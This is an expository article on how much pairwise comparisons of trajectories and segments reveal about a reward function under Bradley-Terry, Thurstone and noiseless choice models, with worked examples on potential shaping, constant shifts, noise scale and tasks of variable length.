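# What comparisons of trajectories reveal about a reward function under Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and noiseless choice

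## Rewards, trajectories and what it means to identify a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts step by step in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to every step the agent can take. This function is easy to write for a board game, say 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, but nobody knows exactly how to write one for a robot that should fold laundry. Reward learning tries to estimate the reward function from evidence about what people want. Often this evidence is a comparison, in which a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one.

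Two different reward functions can lead to exactly the same choices for every pair of behaviours, in which case no number of comparisons can show which of the two is right. Researchers then call the reward function partially identifiable. How much about it remains undetermined depends on what people compare (short clips or whole courses of behaviour) and on how their choices arise from the reward, including how often they err.

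The method grew out of tasks where an expert could neither write a reward function nor show the right behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had in mind swarm robotics, where the goal is a property of the whole swarm. Nobody knows what to reward in a single robot, but an expert can watch a run and rank it against the best one so far. On two simulated problems, a car that must climb out of a valley and a cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. They showed people clips of one to two seconds instead of whole runs, and the average judgment took three to five seconds, so they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as in the earlier work with less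 than ten times the human time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, write that the most influential use since then has arguably been fine-tuning large language models.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to each transition from s to s′ by action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

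A trajectory is a complete course of behaviour from a starting state. A segment is any finite stretch of one. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, where the reward t steps in counts γ to the power t:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

Rewards of 1, 0 and 2 with γ = 0.9 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is 3. For a segment, steps are counted from the segment's first step, wherever that step lies in the trajectory.

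Some tasks end, which is usually represented by a terminal state that the agent can never leave and where every further reward is 0. Conventions differ a little between papers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which worked out the formal account of identification, assumes finitely many states and actions and a γ strictly between 0 and 1. Knox and colleagues mostly set γ = 1 and let tasks end.

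A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The transitions are random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy can produce different trajectories. Its expected return is the average return over those trajectories. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A person comparing two clips sees only outcomes that happened, while optimality depends on an average over all the outcomes that could have happened.

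### A safe and a risky action

Knox and colleagues built a small decision problem in which this difference is decisive. The agent chooses once, from one starting state. The safe action always gives 0, and the risky action gives +1.1 or −1.0 with equal chance. The original rewards are ten times as large, which doesn't change the problem. Every branch then leads to a terminal state, so there are only three trajectories: safe, win and loss. Discounting has no effect because the only reward comes at the first step.

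The expected return of the risky action is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.05, so it beats the safe action by 0.05. With a prize of 0.9, the expected return is −0.05 and the safe action is best. The two actions have the same expected return when the prize is 1.0.

Prizes of 1.1 and 0.9 put the three returns in the same order, with the win highest and the loss lowest. Ordinal information, meaning which return is larger, therefore can't distinguish the two prizes. That requires cardinal information, meaning how large the differences between returns are relative to one another. To test whether a kind of data carries cardinal information, we can check whether it distinguishes 1.1 from 0.9.

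### Identification and harmless ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f from reward functions to data, where f(R) is everything the source would reveal with unlimited observations if the reward function were R. For noisy comparisons, f(R) is the list of choice probabilities, one for each pair on offer, because the frequency of each choice converges to its probability over enough repetitions. For noiseless comparisons, it is an ordering. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and a learning algorithm may return either. The function f therefore sorts all reward functions into groups, and an observer can at best identify the right group. This assumes that the data arise as f describes, which is never quite true of human judgments.

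Groups of this kind are usually infinite, so it is more practical to describe one by the changes that turn one member into another. We say that f determines R "up to" a set of changes T when two reward functions give the same data if and only if some change in T turns one into the other. For example, the differences in height between towns determine their altitudes up to a constant added to all of them. The definition requires both that every change in T leaves the data the same and that any two reward functions with the same data are linked by a change in T. Some proofs establish only the first condition. The data are then invariant to the changes in T, but the true ambiguity may be larger.

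Anything computed from f(R) is at least as ambiguous as f(R) itself. For example, a choice model is a rule that gives the probability of choosing one item over another from their returns. If two reward functions give every trajectory the same return, they therefore predict the same choices between trajectories under any choice model.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Let g(R) be what one wants to compute from the reward, for example an optimal policy. The ambiguity of f is harmless for g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In the example, suppose the data show only that the prize is between 1.05 and 3. The risky action is best over that whole range, so the ambiguity is harmless for choosing between the two actions. If we add another safe action that pays 0.2, the risky action beats it only when the prize exceeds 1.4, so the same ambiguity now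 leaves the best action undetermined. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar point about learning from demonstrations. An inferred reward that misses an expert's real aims is acceptable for imitating the expert if it helps the imitation, but not for understanding the expert.

Knox and colleagues call a model of preference identifiable if every reward function that best fits unlimited data has the same optimal policies as the true one. Many different reward functions can meet this condition, and Skalse and colleagues would call the ambiguity among them harmless for finding optimal policies. Knox and colleagues also treat the discount factor as unknown, while Skalse and colleagues take it as given. Two papers can therefore seem to disagree about whether a reward is identifiable when they are only using different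 definitions.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) raise a more substantial objection in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They argue that the test for harmlessness is hard to check outside simple cases and gives only a yes or a no. If the data leave the prize anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the test fails even though the wrong action loses at most 0.05. If the prize could be anywhere from 0 to 21, the test also fails, but playing safe could lose 10. They propose computing each option's largest loss over the feasible set, which is their term for the set of rewards that fit the data, and choosing the option for which that loss is smallest. This seems more useful in practice than the yes-or-no test, but it requires the feasible set as input, so somebody still has to work out which changes to the reward the data leave open.

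### Changes to a reward function

A few changes are enough to describe most of the known results. The table defines each one and applies it to the example. Its last column gives the expected return of the risky action minus that of the safe one.

| Change | New reward | Number used | Safe, win, loss | Lead of risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | R | – | 0, 1.1, −1.0 | 0.05 |
| Constant shift | R + c | c = 2 | 2, 3.1, 1.0 | 0.05 |
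| Positive scaling | cR, with c > 0 | c = 10 | 0, 11, −10 | 0.5 |
| Potential shaping | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Φ = 0.3 at the start | −0.3, 0.8, −1.3 | 0.05 |
| k-initial potential shaping | the same, with Φ = k at every starting state | k = −1 | 1, 2.1, 0 | 0.05 |
| Successor redistribution | any with the same expected reward for each state and action | win 0.06, loss 0.04 | 0, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Zero-preserving monotonic change | any with the same order of rewards and the same zeros | prize 0.9 | 0, 0.9, −1.0 | −0.05 |
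| Free change where nothing can happen | anything on transitions that never occur | 1,000 for landing in the win state by the safe action | 0, 1.1, −1.0 | 0.05 |

Positive scaling only changes the unit of reward, so it never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to the reward of each step can change the best policy when the agent can influence how long a task lasts. It doesn't in the example, because each of the three trajectories has exactly one step before the end. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world where the reward is -1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the best policy now avoids the goal. Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that their comparisons didn't determine this constant, and they normalised the learned rewards to an average of zero.

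Potential shaping goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who wanted to give an agent helpful hints without altering its task. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and zero to terminal states. With γ = 0.9, a step from a state with potential 2 to a state with potential 5 earns an extra 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Over a segment nearly all of these extras cancel. For two steps with rewards r₀ and r₁, the new return is

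r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The middle potential cancels. In general, the return of a segment of n steps changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over a whole trajectory with γ below 1, the γⁿΦ(sₙ) term goes to zero, so the return falls by Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected return from a given state therefore falls by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

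Bonuses without this structure can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes a bicycle that receives a reward of −1 per step on its way to a goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, one step forward and one back earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the bicycle then does better by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. A difference in potentials would also subtract 3 for the step back, so the round trip would earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

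Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), which is −10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. In a task that never ends, the equivalence is exact, and every trajectory's return rises by 10. In a task that ends, the two differ. The terminal state must have potential 0, because no later step can cancel any potential left there. Shaping therefore adds 1 to each step before the last and 10 to the last, which still raises the return by exactly 10 however long the episode lasts. A constant shift adds only 1 to the last step, so it raises the return of a one-step episode by 1 and that of a ten-step episode by about 6.5, which favors longer episodes.

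Shaping can change comparisons between whole trajectories when their starting states have different potentials. Suppose a task can start in either of two states, with potentials 2 and 5. A trajectory from the state with potential 2 has a return of 4, and one from the state with potential 5 has a return of 6. After shaping, the returns are 2 and 1, so the order has flipped. The optimal policies are unchanged because the agent does not choose where it starts. k-initial potential shaping prevents such flips because every trajectory loses the same k. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse. If a change to the reward lowers the return of every trajectory by the same k, it must be k-initial potential shaping, apart from changes on transitions that no trajectory includes. They prove this by recovering the potential from the returns. From any state the agent can reach, the old and new returns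 of the rest of the trajectory differ by an amount that depends only on that state, and this amount is the potential.

Successor redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. In the table, the win and the loss become 0.06 and 0.04, which still average 0.05. The best action is unchanged, but someone who judged outcomes by these rewards would now rank even the loss above the safe result. The change also depends on the transition probabilities. If the chance of winning fell to 0.4, the original rewards would give the risky action an expected reward of 0.44 − 0.60 = −0.16, while the altered ones would give it 0.048. Redistribution is therefore consistent with a result of Ng and colleagues, who showed that any change other than potential shaping and positive linear transformation may lead to worse policies unless one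 assumes more about the environment. Redistribution does assume more, namely the transition probabilities. It is impossible if the reward may depend only on the state and the action, as many papers assume.

A zero-preserving monotonic change keeps the order of all the rewards and keeps zero at zero, but it can stretch or shrink the gaps between them by any amount. Changing the prize from 1.1 to 0.9 is one example, and it is the only change in the table that alters which action is best.

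The reward can be changed freely on impossible transitions and, if only full trajectories are compared, on all unreachable ones. A transition is impossible if its probability is zero, like landing in the win state by the safe action. It is unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state includes it. Every impossible transition is unreachable, and so is a possible transition in a part of the environment that the agent can never get to. A segment from that part could still include the transition, if anyone could produce such a segment for comparison. The reward on an unreachable transition has no effect on any full trajectory, so a learning algorithm can set it to 1,000 as easily as 0. If someone later alters the environment so that the transition does occur, the arbitrary value will affect full trajectories.

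## The three choice models and how label frequencies become return differences

Whether comparisons can expose a change to the reward depends on how the judge's choices arise from the returns. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone describe a judge who sometimes errs, and the noiseless model describes one who never does, but all three have the same form. If trajectory 1 has return G₁ and trajectory 2 has return G₂, then

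P(1 preferred to 2) = F(G₁ − G₂).

F is the link function. It never decreases, and F(−d) = 1 − F(d), because exactly one of the two trajectories wins. It follows that F(0) = ½. The models differ only in the shape of F:

- Bradley-Terry: F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), the logistic function.
- Thurstone: F(d) = N(d/(σ√2)), where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
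- Noiseless: F(d) is 1 if d is positive, ½ if d is zero and 0 if d is negative.

Both β and σ express the noise scale. A judge with a larger β or a smaller σ makes fewer mistakes.

### Where the link functions come from

All three models follow from assuming that the judge perceives each return G with a random error ε and picks the trajectory with the larger G + ε. The judge picks trajectory 1 if G₁ + ε₁ > G₂ + ε₂, or equivalently if ε₂ − ε₁ < G₁ − G₂. F is therefore the cumulative distribution function of ε₂ − ε₁, and the distribution of the errors determines the choice model.

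The account comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. A person shown the same two specimens again doesn't always give the same answer, so he concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate. His general law lets each specimen have its own amount of fluctuation and lets the errors within a pair be correlated. Case V, the last of his successive simplifications, gives all specimens the same standard deviation σ. If the errors are also independent and normal, their difference is normal with variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2, which gives the second formula above.

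Assuming independent errors is not very restrictive, because whatever the two errors share cancels in the comparison. For example, Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood will see more merit in both specimens. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that if every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the judge behaves exactly like one with independent errors of standard deviation σ√(1 − r). With r = 0.5, errors of standard deviation 1 act like independent errors of standard deviation 0.71.

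In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive "worth" π and postulated that item 1 beats item 2 with probability π₁/(π₁ + π₂) (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). They did not derive this formula from assumptions about errors. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929. If we write the worth as π = e^(βG) and divide top and bottom by π₁, the formula becomes a logistic function of G₁ − G₂.

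R. Duncan Luce arrived at the Bradley-Terry model in a third way in 1959. His Choice Axiom applies to sets of any size. In Yellott's equivalent statement, each option has a value v, and its probability of being chosen is its value divided by the total value of the options in the set. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on which other options are in the set. When the set has two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

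There is also an error distribution that leads to Bradley-Terry. The proof in Yellott's paper, of a result by Eric Holman and Anthony Marley, is short. Give each trajectory a random waiting time T with an exponential distribution of rate v = e^(βG), so that trajectories with high returns tend to finish sooner. The chance that trajectory 1 finishes first is

∫₀^∞ v₁e^(−v₁t) · e^(−v₂t) dt = v₁/(v₁ + v₂),

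which is the Bradley-Terry probability. A waiting time of rate v is a waiting time Y of rate 1 divided by v, so −ln T = βG − ln Y. The trajectory with the shortest waiting time is therefore the one with the largest βG − ln Y. The quantity −ln Y has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Dividing by β gives a judge who perceives each return with an independent Gumbel error whose standard deviation is about 1.28/β.

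Yellott gives one reason to assume that errors are Gumbel. A person might choose among one cup each of coffee, tea and milk, or among k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases, and among independent errors of Thurstone's kind, only Gumbel errors guarantee this for every k. The assumption hardly matters for pairs, because pairwise choices depend only on the difference between the two errors, and Yellott shows that other, rather contrived error distributions also have a logistic difference.

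The noiseless model is the limit of either noisy model. As σ shrinks to zero or β grows without bound, any positive difference in return becomes large relative to the errors, and F approaches a step function at zero.

### The frequencies in the example

The safe action has a return of 0, while the risky action returns 1.1 for a win and −1.0 for a loss. If a win returned only 0.9, the safe action would become the better one. The table gives the probability that the judge picks the better trajectory of each pair, with β = 1 for Bradley-Terry and σ = 1 for Thurstone. The last column is for a judge who errs 10% of the time on any pair, however far apart the two returns are.

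| Pair | Prize | Difference in return | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Noiseless | Fixed 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win over safe | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.782 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Win over safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Safe over loss | either | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Win over loss | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.891 | 0.931 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Win over loss | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.870 | 0.910 | 1 | 0.9 |

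Lowering the prize changes the Bradley-Terry frequency for win over safe from 0.750 to 0.711, and the one for win over loss from 0.891 to 0.870. Thurstone's frequencies also fall, but the noiseless labels stay the same. Only the labels from the two noisy models can therefore be used to tell whether the prize makes the gamble worthwhile.

### Inverting the link function

If F is strictly increasing, every difference in return has its own choice probability, so we can run the formula backwards. For Bradley-Terry the inverse is

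G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of choosing trajectory 1. A frequency of 0.750 means odds of about 3.0 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3.0 is 1.1. For Thurstone the inverse is

G₁ − G₂ = σ√2 · N⁻¹(p).

A frequency of 0.782 corresponds to a point 0.778 standard deviations above the mean of the normal curve, and 0.778 × 1.414 is again 1.1. Thurstone's 1927 paper contains this equation for σ = 1, with √2 written as 1.4142. In both cases the answer is exact if p is the true probability and F is the right function with the right noise scale.

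Skalse and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry inversion in their proofs. They attribute the cardinal information to the precise structure of Bradley-Terry noise and warn that many other kinds of noise don't provide it. The warning is correct, but the logistic curve isn't required. Yellott's argument covers any independent, identically distributed errors whose difference has a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function, and both normal and Gumbel errors meet this condition.

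Inverting a choice model to get a return difference requires a probability, but a single label records only a win or a loss. Thurstone first assumed that one observer judges each pair often enough to give a stable proportion. He then extended the method to a group in which everyone judges each pair once, which he considered safe "if the group is not split in some curious way".

The recovered return difference between win and loss must equal the difference between win and safe plus the difference between safe and loss. Under Bradley-Terry this means that the odds multiply, so 3.00 × 2.72 = 8.17, which corresponds to a probability of 0.891. Under Thurstone the positions on the normal curve add instead, so a judge with the same first two frequencies, 0.750 and 0.731, would choose the win over the loss with probability 0.902. Even if the first two frequencies were known perfectly, separating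 0.891 from 0.902 by two standard errors would take more than 3,000 judgments of the third pair. Bradley likewise reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, including in a test of typewriter carbon papers. He compares the choice between them to the choice between logits and probits, the two standard curves for dose and response in biology. Bradley-Terry is the convention in language model training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss function as a standard component of reward models that output a single score.

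Differences calculated separately from real counts rarely add up exactly. Bradley works through a taste test in which people compared four versions of a product. They chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, version 2 over version 3 in 46 of 63, and version 3 over version 1 in 39 of 54. Inverting each frequency separately with β = 1 gives differences of 1.39, 1.00 and 0.96. The last two should add up to the first, but they come to 1.95. Bradley instead computes the worths that make all the counts together most likely. The fitted differences are 1.57, 0.82 and 0.75, which do add up, and a statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model. The fitted worths also imply that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time. Nobody had compared those two directly, but comparisons with the other versions linked them.

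The noiseless model has no inverse because a frequency of 1 is compatible with every positive difference. Its labels reveal only the sign of the difference. By contrast, a Bradley-Terry judge with β = 10 wrongly prefers the safe trajectory to the win about 17 times in a million when the prize is 1.1 and about 123 times in a million when it is 0.9. Unlimited labels would therefore distinguish the two prizes, as they would at any finite β. The size of the difference is lost only in the limit, where the judge makes no errors.

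### Level and unit

Even a perfect inversion doesn't determine the level of the returns. F depends only on differences in return, so adding 5 to the return of every trajectory changes no frequency. Some convention has to fix the level, so Bradley makes the worths sum to 1, and Thurstone sets one specimen's value to zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a practical consequence for language models: the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model rank answers against one another, but they don't provide a threshold above which an answer is good enough.

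Adding a constant to the reward changes the returns of longer segments by more, so comparing segments of different lengths can reveal the constant.

In both noisy models, the difference in return d appears only in combination with the noise scale, as βd or d/σ. Inverting the label frequencies therefore gives d in the units of the reward only if the noise scale is known, and otherwise gives only βd or d/σ. Suppose the true prize and loss are 1.1 and −1.0, and the judge is more careful than average, with β = 2. The label frequencies would be the same if β were 1 and the prize and loss were twice as large, so a learning algorithm that assumes β = 1 will conclude that the prize is 2.2 and the loss −2.0.

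An unknown noise scale adds only a common positive factor on the return differences to whatever else the comparisons leave open. If we multiply the reward function by a positive number c, every return is also multiplied by c, and a judge with noise parameter β/c chooses with the same frequencies as before. Conversely, suppose that reward R₁ with β₁ and reward R₂ with β₂ produce identical frequencies. Inverting the frequencies gives β₁d₁ = β₂d₂ for the return differences d₁ and d₂ of every pair, so each difference under R₂ is β₁/β₂ times the difference under R₁. Skalse and colleagues treat β as given, so scaling doesn't appear in their results on noisy comparisons.

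This ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy. In the example, measured in units of 1/β, the gap between win and safe is ln(0.750/0.250) = 1.1 and the gap between safe and loss is 1.0. The risky action is better by half the difference between these gaps, or 0.05/β, which is positive for every β. The choice depends only on the ratio of the two gaps, which can be computed without knowing the noise scale.

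Qualities such as the beauty of a rug pattern have no natural unit, so in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* Thurstone suggested measuring them in standard deviations of the judge's own fluctuating impressions. A difference of 2 then means twice the typical error in perceiving a single item.

Gaps between items can be measured in a common unit only if the amount of noise is the same for every item, or at least known for each. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with unequal noise. The errors for specimens A, B and C have standard deviations in the ratio 1:1.5:2.25. B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B. Judges still prefer B to A as often as they prefer C to B, in 71% of cases, because the larger gap comes with proportionally larger noise. The Case V formula would give the same value for both gaps.

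### A judge who errs at a fixed rate

In the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, label frequencies reveal the size of a return difference because mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Noise that doesn't depend on the gap gives no such information, as the last column of the table shows. A judge who gets 10% of all pairs wrong, whatever the gap, chooses the win over the safe trajectory with frequency 0.9 for both prizes. This judge's link function jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at zero and is flat on either side, so the frequencies reveal only which return is larger, as they would for a judge who never errs.

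Treating the fixed-rate judge as a Bradley-Terry judge with β = 1 produces a contradiction. Each label frequency of 0.9 implies a return difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The difference between win and loss should be the sum of the two smaller differences, 4.4, but the label frequency for that pair also gives 2.2.

In an intermediate case, label frequencies depend on the size of the gap only up to a point. Suppose the error on each trajectory is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The judge is then always right about gaps of 2 or more, so a frequency of 1 shows only that the gap is at least 2. In the example, the judge always prefers the win to the loss, but the gap between them can still be recovered from the two smaller gaps. Their frequencies of 0.899 and 0.875 give gaps of 1.1 and 1.0, which add up to 2.1. If the prize were 5, every comparison involving the win would be certain,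 and the data would show only that the prize is at least 2.

Careless answers on top of graded errors don't remove the cardinal information either. Suppose a Bradley-Terry judge with β = 1 answers at random on 30% of occasions. A probability p becomes 0.15 + 0.7p, so 0.750 falls to 0.675 and 0.711 to 0.648. The new link function is still strictly increasing, and anyone who knows the 30% can undo it before inverting the logistic curve. Even someone who doesn't know the percentage can recover the order. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, found in simulations with moderate noise that replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on how well their method recovered a ranking. A ranking gives only the order, however, and distances are easier to distort. If we apply the ordinary Bradley-Terry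 inversion to this judge's frequencies, the gap of 1.1 becomes 0.73 and the gap of 2.1 becomes 1.23, so the larger gap shrinks by more than the smaller one.

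## What noisy comparisons of segments reveal

Under Bradley-Terry or Thurstone, if a judge chooses between the same two segments often enough, how often they pick each one gives the difference between the segments' returns. How much these differences reveal about the reward function depends on which segments the judge compares, and mostly on whether they are allowed to differ in length.

Skalse and colleagues prove the most favorable result. They assume a judge who follows Bradley-Terry with a known β and compares every pair of segments that contain no impossible transitions. The segments can start in any state and have any length, including zero. The choice probabilities then determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, but not the rewards of impossible ones.

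### One step against no steps

Half of the proof is immediate. Impossible transitions never occur in these segments, so changing their rewards does not affect any segment's return or any choice probability.

For the other half, take any possible transition from s to s′ by action a. The judge compares the one-step segment (s,a,s′) with the empty segment (s), which starts in s and stops there. The return of the first is R(s,a,s′). The return of the second is a sum of no terms, which is 0. The judge therefore chooses the step with probability

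p = e^(βR(s,a,s′)) / (e^(βR(s,a,s′)) + 1),

and inverting the link function gives

R(s,a,s′) = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)).

Repeating this for every possible transition gives the whole reward function. The same proof works for Thurstone, with σ√2 · N⁻¹(p) on the right-hand side. If the noise scale is unknown, the comparisons determine the rewards up to a common positive factor.

In the example with the safe and the risky action, a judge with β = 1 chooses the winning step over nothing with probability 0.750, the losing step with probability 0.269 and the safe step with probability 0.5. Inverting these probabilities gives rewards of 1.1, −1.0 and 0. The probabilities also reveal changes to the reward that never affect the optimal policy. Potential shaping with a potential of 0.3 at the start lowers the reward of the safe step to −0.3 and its probability to 0.426. Successor redistribution that makes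 the win worth 0.06 and the loss 0.04 would change their probabilities to 0.515 and 0.510. Choosing between the two actions doesn't require this much detail, but it becomes useful if the odds of winning change later, because the rewards of the separate outcomes still hold.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the result depends on very flexible comparisons, such as those with empty segments. These are strange questions to ask a person. In a grid world where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, a judge with β = 1 should prefer an empty segment to a single step 73% of the time, even if the step leads straight towards the goal, but real people would probably answer differently.

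The empty segment is convenient but not essential. A two-step segment and its own first step differ in return by γR(s₁,a₁,s₂), so comparing them gives the reward of the second step if γ is known. This covers every transition that can follow another one. A transition out of a starting state that the agent never re-enters can't follow another, but the judge can compare it with a transition whose reward we already know. Skalse and colleagues left the effect of a minimum and maximum segment length to future work. This argument settles the case of a minimum of one step and a maximum of two, where the limits lose no information.

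### Segments of equal length

In practice, the two segments in a pair usually have the same length, as they do in the work of Christiano and colleagues. Suppose we add c to the reward of every transition. Without discounting, the return of an n-step segment rises by nc, so the difference between two such segments is

(G₁ + nc) − (G₂ + nc) = G₁ − G₂.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so no choice probability changes, whatever the link function. The same is true with discounting within the segments, because both returns then rise by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), which also cancels. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) was an early paper to point out that this shift may change the behaviour that reinforcement learning produces from the reward, even though it doesn't affect comparisons of equally long segments.

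Noisy comparisons of one-step segments determine the reward function up to a constant shift. Suppose one transition, used as a reference, has unknown reward r. Comparing every other possible transition with it gives R − r for each, so choosing a value for r fixes the whole function. In the example, the three rewards could be 1.1, 0 and −1.0, or equally well 6.1, 5 and 4.0.

This requires comparisons between steps from different states. In language model training, judges usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant that depends on the prompt then leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. This is harmless as long as the model only chooses a response and doesn't influence the prompt. In a task with many steps, a separate constant for each state can change the best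 policy. Adding 5 to the reward of every action in one state doesn't affect comparisons between steps from that state, but it gives the agent a reason to keep returning there. The clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally started in different states, so their comparisons could link the states.

### Tasks that can end at different times

The undetermined shift matters when the agent can influence how long a task lasts. Knox and colleagues call a task variable-horizon if trajectories of different lengths are possible from at least one state. They show that in such tasks, comparisons of equal-length segments based on sums of rewards don't generally determine the optimal policies, even if the judge's choices are noisy.

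In their grid world, raising the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes the agent avoid the goal. Every three-step segment that doesn't run past the goal returns −3 with the first reward and +3 with the second, so judges comparing two such segments choose each one half the time in both cases. With γ = 0.9 and the first reward, an agent three steps from the goal gets a return of −2.71 if it goes straight there and −10 if it never arrives. With the second reward, those returns are 2.71 and 10.

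A reward of 0 per step also fits these choices, and normalising the learned rewards to an average of zero would select it. The agent would then have no reason to reach the goal or avoid it. Normalisation selects one of the shifted functions, but the comparisons provide no evidence that it is the right one.

In an example from Frye and Feige, shifting every reward by the wrong constant makes an agent do damage. The agent has to reach a goal, and a movable box is in the way. A short, five-step route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A safe route takes seven steps. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise, so the short route returns 0 and the safe one returns 1. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the short route returns −5 and the safe one −6, so the agent now prefers the short route.

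For a general shift c, the returns are 5c and 1 + 7c, so the short route is better whenever c is below −0.5. If c is positive, each further step adds to the return, and without discounting the agent does best by never finishing. The safe route is therefore the best plan only for shifts between −0.5 and 0, and we can't tell from equal-length comparisons whether the learned function's shift lies in this range. Frye and Feige concede that designers could tune the average reward by trial and error. But they would have to repeat this for every new task, and trying a bad value is itself unsafe. Their method trains the policy directly on the human choices, without a reward function.

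Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all episodes of variable length. In simulated robot tasks where an episode would normally end when the robot fell over, they replaced that ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each episode from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode. They gave a different reason for these changes, which was that the moment an episode ends reveals information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity of the shift partly explains why forcing all episodes to the same length is so common, although they know of no paper that justifies the practice this way.

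Whether a shift has made endings too attractive or too unattractive depends largely on loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, an agent that can repeat a loop with a positive return has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative return, the agent has a reason to end the episode. A constant shift changes a loop's return by c times its length, so it can make a negative return positive. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) used the largest loop return to predict which of two learning methods would do better. Over 1,080 runs in tasks with deterministic transitions, it was highly predictive of the differences in performance.

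### Segments that run past the end

Knox and colleagues propose a stopgap for tasks that end. They fix the reward at 0 for every step after the end and add segments that finish early to the data. These segments have the same nominal length as the others, but some of their steps lie in the terminal state. A constant shift in the reward no longer cancels when one of them is compared with a segment that has more steps before the end, because the shift applies only to those steps.

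Suppose one segment in the grid world reaches the goal on its first step and then spends two steps in the terminal state, while another consists of three real steps. With a reward of −1 per real step, their returns are −1 and −3, and a judge with β = 1 chooses the first segment with probability 0.881. With a reward of +1, the returns are 1 and 3, and the probability is 0.119. This comparison, which was missing from the data, therefore distinguishes the two reward functions. For one-step segments, the remedy is equivalent to comparing with an empty segment, because a single step in the terminal state also has a return of 0.

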